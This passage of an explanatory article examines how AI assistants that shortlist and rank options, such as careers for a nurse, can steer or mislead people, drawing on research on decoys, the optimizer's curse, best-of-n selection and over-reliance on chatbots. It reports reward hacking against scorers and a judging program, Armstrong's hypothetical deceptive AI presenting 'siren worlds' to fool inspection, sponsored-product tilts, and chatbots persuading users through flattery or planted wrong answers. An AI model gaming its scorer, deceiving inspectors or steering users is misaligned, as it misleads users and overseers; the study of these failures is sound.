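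A chatbot's comparison of jobs may be more like a laboratory test of the decoy effect than like a wine aisle. It describes a few options by salary, hours and commuting time, and the effect is most reliable when options are described with numbers. To push medical sales, a selector could add a second sales job with lower pay and longer hours. The nurse would never take it, but it might make the first sales job look more attractive. Which?, the British consumer organisation, reports that the country's competition authority regards decoys as almost always harmful to consumers.

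### Assistants that misread the menu

An assistant can also make a mistake before it ranks anything. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an assistant that receives a menu S, interprets it as some other menu I(S), and recommends the option it ranks highest in I(S). The user sees the recommendation but not I(S). The assistant may overlook options in S or recommend one that isn't there. For example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the AI recommends an article from a political science journal because it interprets "economics" too broadly.

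Kops and Tsakas assume only that the AI understands inclusion, so that if one menu is part of another, the AI's reading of the first is part of its reading of the second. Under this assumption, every recommendation can agree with the user's preferences while the AI's preferences differ from hers. Suppose the nurse ranks school nursing first, the day-shift post second and medical sales last. Her assistant recommends school nursing whenever it is on the menu and otherwise the day-shift post, even when asked about sales alone. She has no complaints, but the assistant might rank sales first and fail each time to read it as one of the options. An update that fixed the misreading would then make it recommend sales.

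Kops and Tsakas describe stricter conditions under which an observer can work out the AI's preferences from its recommendations. Under the strictest, which is the usual economic test of rational choice, an AI that ever picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. A full check needs a recommendation from every possible menu, and ten jobs make 1,023 menus. The nurse won't collect that many recommendations, though a laboratory could.

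### Assistants that rank correctly

A correct ranking doesn't guarantee a good choice either. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. Without AI, a shopper compares the two products that a shop carries. With an AI assistant, she compares the two of the three that are best for her. Both comparisons involve two products, so only the selection and the prices change.

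Shoppers in this model overweight whatever stands out. If two products' prices differ by a larger proportion than their qualities do, shoppers count price in full and quality only in part. In this invented example, which follows the model's rules for choice, quality counts half. A shopper values the quality of products A, B and C at £100, £80 and £40.

- The shop sells A for £40 and C for £12. Price stands out, so A seems to offer her 50 − 40 = 10 and C 20 − 12 = 8. She buys A, and her true gain is 100 − 40 = 60.
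- An assistant now gives her access to B at £26, and competition pushes A down to £38. Her true gain would be 62 from A and 54 from B, with C far behind. The assistant correctly shows her A and B, with A on top. Price still stands out, so A seems to offer 50 − 38 = 12 and B 40 − 26 = 14. She buys B and gains 54.

She is worse off by 6, even though her best option was on the list, correctly ranked and cheaper than before. Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, and it affects only some shoppers. When the shop carries A and C, shoppers as a whole gain from the assistant in every solved case of the model.

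An agent that picked the top-ranked product would have got her A. But sellers respond to that kind of agent too. Because it gives quality its full weight, the maker of the best product can sometimes raise its price, which leaves some buyers worse off than they were without AI. These results come from a model, and nobody has measured how often the paradox occurs. Still, the AI in the model already knows exactly what each shopper wants, so better knowledge of her preferences wouldn't by itself remove the problem.

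### What agents pick for people

An agent that chooses on someone's behalf works like a selector that shortlists only one option. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared such agents' picks with people's own tastes. For each of 1,000 American users, they had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that the user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised one received the user's age, gender, ten other followed pages and a summary of their posts. As a baseline, the researchers picked from each pair at random.

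Both agents leaned towards popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. Both also covered a narrower range of topics, with a drop of 0.21 for the generic agent and 0.31 for the personalised one. These effects are small, and the data come from a Facebook application that closed in 2012.

The second study had a better baseline, because 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150, and agents running on GPT-5-mini chose from the same catalogues. The generic agent's picks were 2.2 standard deviations more mainstream than people's own, but also more varied. The personalised agent's picks were 0.74 standard deviations less mainstream than people's own. They were also 0.18 standard deviations less varied on one measure and about equally varied on another. People with unusually varied tastes didn't generally get more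 varied picks from their personalised agents. So personalised agents don't generally make people's choices more mainstream, and the better-supported worry is that they narrow the range of what one person chooses.

Matz and colleagues also showed some human participants the catalogue in random order and others the catalogue sorted by a generic or personalised AI. All 150 items stayed available, and the order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's choices were. If that holds more widely, leaving items out matters more than moving them down the page, at least when the list is short enough to browse.

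### Haven't people always chosen from lists?

Editors choose which stories to put on the front page, shops which wines to stock, and parties which candidates to put on the ballot. If people could govern their own lives despite this, a chatbot's shortlist may not seem new.

The loss formula applies to a wine shelf exactly as it applies to a chatbot. In the model by Guo and colleagues, the shop without AI hides a product that the assistant reveals. A nurse who used to hear about jobs from a single staffing agency may well lose less with an AI system, even a slightly biased one.

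But older lists are easier to work around. Everyone in the shop sees the same shelf, so customers can discuss it and a rival can advertise what is missing. A voter who dislikes a candidate knows which party nominated him. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) makes a similar point about online advertising. Traditional ads are separate from other results, so users can scroll past them, block them or learn to spot them. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the promotion can be part of what sounds like impartial advice, for instance through what the assistant emphasises, so users have no separate item to skip.

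Personalised feeds and search results had weakened these defences before chatbots arrived, so the difference is one of degree. The comparison with shops and editors gives good reason to doubt that someone else's shortlist always destroys control, but it is much less reassuring when one person sees the list once, in private, with no sign of where it was cut.

### More selectors and longer lists

Competition between assistants can reduce some of the harm. If the nurse consults several assistants, she chooses from all their shortlists together, which in the shortlist model can reduce her loss but never increase it. An assistant with different interests might show her A, and her loss would fall to zero. If each of three assistants has an even chance of leaving A out, the chance that all three do so is one in eight when they decide independently, but stays close to one in two when they share the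 same bias. The 11 models that all overestimated salaries in AI jobs suggest that shared biases are a real possibility.

Asking the same assistant for more options works well when there are few futures. If there are five and she asks to see a fourth, the selector has to show her A or B. It would choose B, and her loss would fall from 4 to 2. But if there were 10,000 futures and C were 500th in her own ranking, the selector could show her C and 9,500 worse futures before it had to show her a better one.

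How she asks can matter more than how much she asks for. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request for a table, about thirty tokens (word fragments) long, removed the tilt towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that matters for policy, because neither user education nor comparison sites would solve that problem. For ordinary products, the request is an easy and impressive fix. But a table only helps her compare the options it includes, and it puts everything into the numeric form in which decoys work well.

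The nurse can't tell whether she needs any of these remedies. If A and B had never existed, she would have seen the same list, picked the same job and felt just as content. To calculate her loss, she would have to know the best future in the whole option set, which she can't see. This also weakens competition, because customers leave a bad selector only if they notice that it is bad, and the nurse can remain satisfied with one that leaves her worse off by 4.

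An option she knows from elsewhere does help, because no selector can take it off her list. If a colleague mentions B, her loss falls to 2, whatever the assistant shows her. That protection depends on the colleague having sources of ideas other than the assistant, and it weakens if everyone on the ward asks the same one.

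## Why the best-looking of many futures may not be the best

Suppose the nurse's assistant has no interests of its own, favours no agency, sponsor or early option, and scores every future as accurately as it can. The future it ranks first will still tend to be worse than its score suggests, and the gap usually widens as it scores more futures.

### The optimiser's curse

Any score can be split into two parts:

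score = value + error

Even if the errors in the estimates average zero across all the futures, the estimate for the top-ranked future tends to be too high. A future usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because it was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who take such estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased.

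In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. If the true values are one unit apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case, which made the effect seem to shrink faster than it does. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) traced the mistake to an error in their simulation.

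A career search usually covers many options of varying worth. Suppose each future's score is its value plus an error. Suppose also that value and error are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in scores then comes from value and half from error, so on average a future is worth half its score.

| Futures searched | Winner's average score | Winner's average value | Average value of the best future in the set |
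|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Disappointment, the gap between the winner's score and its real value, grows from 1.1 to 2.7, but the winner's real value grows by the same amount. Under these assumptions, the curse is a reason to distrust the winner's score, but not to search less.

That number matters most when the nurse compares the winner with something she already knows. Suppose that after six years in her present job, she is sure it is worth 1.5 to her. If she resigns because the best of ten careers scores 2.2, she gives up a job worth 1.5 for a career that is worth 1.1 on average.

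Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, which means combining each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. In the normal case, this pulls every score towards the average by a factor of

(variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error)

The correction shrinks the scores, but it can change their order only if some are more reliable than others. Suppose school nursing scores 2, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5, because thousands of nurses have done the job and the pay scales are public. Medical work on an expedition ship scores 3, with an error of 2, because the score is mostly a guess. Multiplying by their factors, 0.8 and 0.2, gives corrected scores of 1.6 and 0.6, so school nursing moves ahead.

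Applying the correction requires knowing how large the errors are. A list of 10,000 scores shows how much the scores vary, but not how much of that variation is error. Finding that out takes outside evidence, such as how people who took these jobs felt about them two years later.

### When a few errors are huge

The reassuring part of the table depends on the scores having no gross errors. Suppose instead that one score in 1,000 has one, perhaps because the system read an annual bonus as a monthly one, and that these errors add between 20 and 1,000 units. All other scores work as before. The winner's average value is still 1.1 with 10 futures and reaches 1.6 with 100, but it drops to 0.8 with 1,000 and to roughly zero with 10,000, which is what a random pick would have given her. A set of 10,000 contains about ten gross errors, and the future with the largest one wins regardless of its actual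 value.

This is a crude approximation of what statisticians call a heavy tail, where extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study how the average value of all options that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails, that average returns to the average of the whole set, so extreme selection achieves nothing. If errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising indefinitely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

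There is little evidence about which case applies in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers the way people would. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They also warn that real errors are probably not independent of value and that future scoring systems may have heavier tails. Results from two small reward models for chatbot answers are very weak evidence about the errors in a forecast of somebody's next ten years. Value can also have a heavy tail. If a few start-ups would make their founders enormously better off, the theorem about vanishing gains may no longer apply, and a wide search may be worthwhile despite the errors it introduces.

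The selected future can be far worse than average, which was the worst outcome considered so far. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But in the paper's worst case, the expected value of what gets selected falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value. This happens only if errors occasionally make terrible futures look enormously better than they are.

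### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described futures of this kind in 2014. He imagined a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil but tightly constrained. People ask it to design future worlds, they inspect the designs, and it faithfully creates any world they approve. It can do harm only by choosing which worlds to present. Armstrong argued that it would design a *siren world*, which seems irresistible on inspection but hides immense suffering. This is possible because people's inspection criteria, meaning their values plus every check they think to make, are far simpler than a whole world. In his scenario, the longer a person studies the siren world, the better she feels she understands her own values.

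That is an extreme case of deliberate steering, but the argument uses the evil AI only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will find them even if nobody built them.

Armstrong argued that the search also turns up *marketing worlds*, the worlds that do best on whatever people check. They could be a problem even if good worlds greatly outnumber sirens, as they may, since a siren needs both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it. Marketing worlds need no designer or hidden evil, but they may be terrible in respects that people don't check. A truly good world is unlikely to score highest, because its people don't spend their time displaying their happiness to possible observers. Armstrong expected a world of puppets that can be made to display anything to outscore a world of independently happy people on any measure known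 in advance. Adding more checks doesn't help if the search takes them into account, since it then finds worlds that pass those checks too.

Armstrong's solution was to search less. People could pick at random among worlds they would call "really great", or they could limit the number of worlds they consider. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future give about 33.5 million possible worlds. Armstrong thought this was too few to contain a marketing world, but likely to include an acceptable world because the decisions are important ones. He added the crucial condition that none of the decisions puts in charge an AI that is itself trying to pass the inspection. When a reader suggested stopping at the first acceptable world, he agreed that this was better than his own proposal for random searches.

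One commenter doubted that narrower searches are safer, because if the space of worlds is divided into small pieces, each piece has on average the same share of acceptable worlds as the whole. Armstrong replied that the search returns only the top-scoring world, so the share isn't what counts. In his example, one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search of 10^102 worlds would then include about 100 acceptable ones, and the chance of including a siren or marketing world would be one in 10^18. In a search of 10^120 worlds, that chance rises to 63%, and if any were included, the search would return one of them.

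The reply works, and the same logic applies to the gross errors above. If one score in 1,000 is a gross error, the best search size is between 100 and 200 futures. But to stop at the right point, the searcher must know how common the traps are. Armstrong's figures were only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones.

The commenter accepted the clarification but objected that the best-seeming world, though probably not the best, need not be worse than a typical acceptable one. If seeming good and being good are unrelated among the worlds that pass inspection, the top scorer is on average as good as a random one. This matches the theorem about heavy-tailed, independent errors, where extreme selection produces an average result, not a below-average one. To show that a wide search does worse than picking an acceptable world at random, Armstrong needs to show that worlds that look better tend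 to be worse. Another commenter suggested this could happen near the top, where real improvements become hard to find while human biases stay about as easy to exploit as before. This is plausible, but it rests on intuition because nobody can observe these worlds.

### Picking the best of n answers

Researchers can come close to testing this with language models. In a method called best-of-n, a model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. On mathematics problems, researchers know which answers are right, so they can see whether generating more answers helps.

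With a perfect scorer it always does. If a model gets a problem right 5% of the time, 100 attempts include at least one right answer with a probability of 99.4%, and a perfect scorer would find it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested an imperfect one. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, write up to 512 answers per question:

| Test | Peak accuracy | Accuracy with 512 answers |
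|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

A reward model ranked 1,000 answers to a question about how many more pounds of laundry one person does than another. Its top choice worked through four numbered steps and arrived at 50 pounds, but the right answer was 100. For another question, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th. It had apparently learned to reward answers that look thorough, and a larger search gives it more of them to choose from.

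A score can also be accurate for almost all responses and still lead to a bad choice. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built an artificial score that matched the true one except at the top. In one version, only the top 5% of responses were affected, and among those a higher score meant a worse response. From about 50 candidates onwards, a more cautious selection method beat taking the highest score by 10%. If any candidate is from the top 5%, the winner will be too, and that is where the score is misleading. Ten random responses have a 40% chance of including one from that group, and 50 have a 92% chance.

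True quality doesn't always decline as the search grows. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad conditions, it changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain which pattern appears by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. In small searches, the advantage goes to whichever group, right answers or wrong ones, has the higher average score. In very large searches, the group whose scores vary more wins because it produces more extreme scores.

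If both groups' scores are normally distributed, and right answers score higher on average but vary less, the two top scores draw level at roughly

n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose right answers score one unit higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 260 answers if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, and at about 7 if it is 1.5. Beyond the crossover, accuracy eventually falls towards zero, which is worse than picking an answer at random. All of these scores are light-tailed, so light tails alone don't prevent this failure. It happens here because the scoring errors depend on whether the answer is right.

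Yano and colleagues found the same conditions in real data. They scored 10,000 answers to each problem, for 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers had higher average scores in every setting, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This is the best evidence for the trade-off that Armstrong's argument depends on. However, it covers only questions with one right answer, and the answers came from older models. Newer reward models may well move the crossover further out. The theory doesn't yet cover open-ended requests like the nurse's.

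Researchers have found ways to reduce this problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n gets worse beyond some number of candidates, and give a more cautious method that doesn't. They also prove that the scorer's errors limit what any method can achieve, however much it searches. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the caution for each prompt based on how the highest scores are distributed.

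Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, they did best by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer, which was right 22.1% of the time. A career assistant that used this penalty would recommend fewer disastrous futures but also penalize the unusual ones that make a wide search attractive.

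### What the person forgot to ask for

A score can be wrong because of a bad forecast, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also counts a requirement that the score leaves out as an error. An error that raises every option's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so an omission does harm only when the options differ on what was left out.

Wahi reports on a working system in which one program judged another's explanations. A change to the explaining program's instructions raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The rise came from using vocabulary that the judging program scored highly, and the explaining program became no more precise at its real job of identifying defects.

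The nurse's request has gaps of the same kind. Bond and colleagues' MBA students left out about half of the objectives they later ticked, so she is unlikely to have listed all of hers. Suppose she asks for good pay and short hours but forgets to mention that she loves looking after patients. Employers often have to pay more for work that people like less, so the top-ranked future may involve less patient contact than average. If patient contact were unrelated to pay and hours, the top-ranked future would be average in that respect.

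Suppose jobs vary as much on what she asked for (pay and hours) as on patient contact, and the correlation between the two is −0.5. In a search of ten jobs, the top-ranked job is 1.5 standard deviations above average on pay and hours and 0.8 below average on patient contact, which is worse than 78% of jobs. In a search of 10,000, it is 3.9 above average on pay and hours and 1.9 below on patient contact, which is worse than 97% of jobs. If she would trade one for the other at equal rates, she still gains from the larger search, because the sum of the two scores rises from 0.8 to 1.9. If she can't do without patient contact, she will hate the well-paid job that the larger search finds.

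A larger search therefore increases the influence of the part of her goal that she put into words. Her control can even look greater on the control test, because any change to her stated wishes now changes the result a great deal. But the part she left unstated has no influence on the ranking.

She will see no sign of this in the winning job, which fits her request better than any job she had imagined. A search of 10,000 jobs would have found one that matched her stated wishes very well whether or not it suited her in other ways. Her approval of its pay and hours is therefore almost no evidence about anything else, though she may take her delight as proof that the job fits her goal.

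Checks that the search didn't use are much better evidence. She could spend a day at the new workplace, or ask someone who left the job why they did. The assistant didn't select for the answers, so they can still surprise her. If she then adds "plenty of patient contact" to her request and searches again, she will probably get a better list. But a job description that promises patient contact will no longer reassure her as much, because the assistant has now searched for that promise. If its developers trained the assistant on people's approval, it may also have learned to find futures that people like her approve of on sight, so even her first reaction is not an independent check.

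## What people do when given more options than they can weigh

If a nurse has a list of possible careers too long to compare properly, she may put off the decision, or make it and be unhappy with it, which psychologists call choice overload. She may also skip the comparison and take whatever an AI assistant ranked first. Researchers have argued for years about whether choice overload exists, because the evidence is mixed. The evidence that people defer to AI is newer and more consistent, but the main experiments used questions with right answers, and there may be no right answer to which career the nurse should choose.

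### Jam and chocolates

In the most famous study of choice overload, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a high-end Californian grocery shop with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off. Collins reports in *Not the jam study again* that 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. But almost 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought jam, compared with 3% at the large one. So about 12 of every 100 passers-by bought jam when there were 6 kinds, and about 2 when there were 24.

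*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes a companion experiment in which people chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed the process more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from 6. As payment, 12% of the people who chose from 30 took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of those who chose from 6.

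Later attempts to repeat these results failed. Scheibehenne ran the jam experiment with 504 people in a German supermarket and found virtually no difference between 6 and 24 jams. Repeating the experiments with chocolates and jelly beans showed no overload either. He and his colleagues then combined every experiment they could find, published or not, for a total of 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large sets averaged 34.

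The results are in standard deviations, with positive numbers for overload and negative numbers for people doing better with more options. The jam study's result was 0.77. The average of all 63 conditions was 0.02, and the true average probably lies between −0.09 and 0.12. Published experiments were somewhat more likely to show overload than unpublished ones, which made the effect look more dependable than it was.

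### How two reviews can both be right

Five years later, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, reviewed 99 observations from 7,202 people and came to a different conclusion. They found that overload was real once they accounted for four conditions. It is more likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they mainly want to save effort.

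The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because an average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Several experiments in the earlier review show this. The numbers are effect sizes on the same scale as before:

| Choice | Condition | Effect of a larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | Clear idea of the ideal chocolate | −0.36 |
| Chocolates | No clear idea | 0.72 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 |
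| Chocolates | Time pressure | 1.21 |
| Pencils | One attribute described | −0.12 |
| Pencils | Six attributes described | 0.81 |

These experiments were small (the one on time pressure had 42 participants), so the exact effect sizes mean little. But pooling the first two groups, regardless of what people knew about their ideal chocolate, would have given an effect of about 0.17 and hidden most of the difference between the groups.

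Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer a more exact explanation. More options bring benefits, such as a better match with a person's tastes, and costs, such as effort and regret. Satisfaction therefore rises with the number of options up to a turning point and then falls. A simple formula of the kind they use is

satisfaction = 2√(T × n) − n

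where n is the number of options and T is the number at which this person is most satisfied. Suppose an experimenter compares 6 options with 24. A person whose T is 9 drops from 8.7 to 5.4, while a person whose T is 19 rises from 15.4 to 18.7. With equal numbers of both, the experimenter finds no effect of the number of options, although it affects every participant.

To test this idea, Zhang and Xu sorted past experiments by the number of options involved. If the turning point varies with conditions, results should disagree most for medium-sized sets, where some people have passed their turning point and others haven't. They found this pattern, and they show mathematically that it is unlikely to arise if satisfaction only rises or only falls as options are added. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments weren't designed to look for a turning point. But a turning point that varies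 would explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no single curve linking the number of options to overload.

One disagreement remains about how to measure overload. Chernev and colleagues concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching afterwards are interchangeable measures. But McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, used a statistical model that accounts for more of the data's structure and found that overload varies substantially with the measure. Böckenholt worked on both papers. If the later one is right, a longer list might make the nurse less likely to decide without making her less happy with her decision, or the reverse.

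### Two products, many charities

The largest experiment on the subject took place on the shopping platforms of the Chinese company Alibaba. In *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied how many products an automated message recommended to 1.6 million consumers who had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it within five minutes. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, the message showed one to four products, always starting with the one the shopper had asked about. Purchases were highest with two products, and the drop beyond two was larger for expensive products and on weekdays.

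Comparing four products is easy, so mental exhaustion is an unlikely cause. Long and colleagues calculate that 64% of the fall in purchases came from people who never clicked on a product. These people gave up before comparing anything in detail, perhaps because they expected to regret a wrong choice. If the nurse reacts the same way, she will close the chat before comparing the ten careers in detail.

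The result shows how to sell more, but not how to help people choose well. A shopper who ignores four face creams may be better off than one who buys the second. The shoppers also already had a favourite, so each extra product competed with something they wanted. A person who asks for ten careers because she has no idea what to do doesn't have a favourite.

In an experiment reported in *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) gave more than 2,248 people £2.50 to keep or donate to real British charities. Showing them more charities raised donations by about 4p, from an average of around £1.60, and left donors more satisfied. Letting them split the money between several charities added 23p. Yeganloo and colleagues conclude that people suffer more from having too few charities to choose from than from having too many, though they formed this interpretation after seeing the data.

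On their other measures, people shown more charities found the decision harder, thought about it more and felt more regret, even as their satisfaction rose. That fits McShane and Böckenholt's view that results depend on the measure used. People also avoided the decision more often when they saw many charities but could give to only one. Choosing a career is closer to that case, because the nurse can't divide her working life among three jobs, at least not at the same time.

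### Not knowing what one wants

Of the four conditions, uncertainty about one's preferences matters most for the nurse. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people with expertise or clear preferences did better with larger sets, by about half a standard deviation compared with everyone else. A nurse who knows she won't work nights can cross out every job with night shifts, and a list of 100 may shrink to 12 before she has compared any two jobs. Psychologists call this elimination by aspects. Without such a rule, she has to weigh the jobs against one another, and the number of pairs grows from 45 for 10 jobs to 4,950 for 100.

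This is also the condition that people asking for life advice are most likely to meet. Shoppers usually know roughly what they want from a jam, but the MBA students in the study by Bond and colleagues overlooked many of their own objectives, and Ji argues that people facing life-changing decisions often don't yet know what they want. However, none of the 63 experimental conditions involved choosing a career, and most involved food or consumer goods. Applying the results to careers therefore assumes that people who are unsure about their lives behave like people who are unsure which product to buy.

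People can know little about a subject and still be sure of their goal. The BehavioralEconomics.com entry *Choice overload* cites work by Hadar and Sood suggesting that sellers should offer more options where customers feel ignorant, as with wine, and fewer where they feel knowledgeable, as with soft drinks. This can be consistent with the finding about preferences, despite the apparent conflict, because someone who knows nothing about wine may be quite sure that she wants something dry for under £10.

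*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models how many options an assistant should show when it has no interests of its own. Users spend effort explaining what they want and looking through the list. When they leave something unsaid, the assistant has to cover the possibilities. If a nurse looking for a job doesn't mention pay, hours or location, and each can be low, medium or high, the assistant needs 27 jobs to cover every combination. In the model, the best list length therefore grows exponentially with the number of features that matter. With 15 features and plausible assumptions about users' effort, the best length is 15 products.

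But users in this model know what they want and always recognise the best option when they see it. Their only difficulty is that explaining it is tedious. If the nurse hasn't mentioned hours because she hasn't made up her mind about them, the assistant has the same reason to show her 27 jobs, but her indecision leaves her no way to pick one.

### Taking the first answer

With a ranking, the nurse can check whether the first job is good enough instead of comparing all 27. People already cope with long lists by taking the first acceptable option, a strategy known as satisficing, and Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest it as one reason overload is so hard to find. But the selector decides which option the nurse reaches first on a ranked list, whereas the first acceptable option on a shop shelf depends partly on where the customer happens to look. Ranking also doesn't remove the difficulty of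 comparing many options, because language models, too, choose less accurately from longer lists.

People don't always follow a ranking. Matz and colleagues found that sorting a catalogue of films, books or podcasts made little difference, and Yeganloo and colleagues found that offering donors a default charity didn't change how much they gave. But people know a good deal about their own taste in films, and they may rely on an AI's answer much more when they find the question hard.

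Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers in the pooled analysis. They used puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. For example, a cup and saucer cost £11 together, and the cup costs £10 more than the saucer. Most people first think the saucer costs £1, but it costs 50p. Participants could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o for help, but they didn't have to use it or believe it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

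The 359 participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all the studies, people who got a wrong answer from the chatbot followed that answer in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but made a different mistake in 7.1%.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer without scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking. Their measure can't fully separate the two. A participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer unread.

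The 79.8% also exaggerates the damage. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, often no doubt by giving the same tempting answer, and those who opened the chat may have been the ones who were stuck. A comparison of accuracy between randomly assigned conditions is better evidence of what the AI caused. These percentages include puzzles on which people had the chatbot but ignored it:

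| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 14. Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people's average accuracy rose by only about 5 points. Access to the chatbot raised their confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who had received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

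The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% among people working without AI. Time-limited participants who used the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3% when it was right, well above people who worked alone with no time limit, and 12.1% when it was wrong. People followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

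In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback, and followed its right answers slightly more often. This is encouraging because they became more selective without becoming more suspicious of every answer. But they also became much better at solving the puzzles alone. A wrong answer from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, against 12 points in the other group.

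The experiment combined money and feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Money plausibly matters because checking takes effort. Dong and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and others that explains overreliance on AI as a decision in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it.

Feedback also clearly affects whether people rely on an AI's advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. Some participants had a helpful model, which argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and others had an unhelpful one, which never did. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful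 model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the helpful model persuaded people 38% of the time, no more often than the unhelpful one, at 48%.

People's trust in the model was high from the beginning and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. With feedback, they relied on language models more than on human advisers, by 83% to 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The questions were hard, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two answers, so participants had little knowledge of their own to set against the model's arguments.

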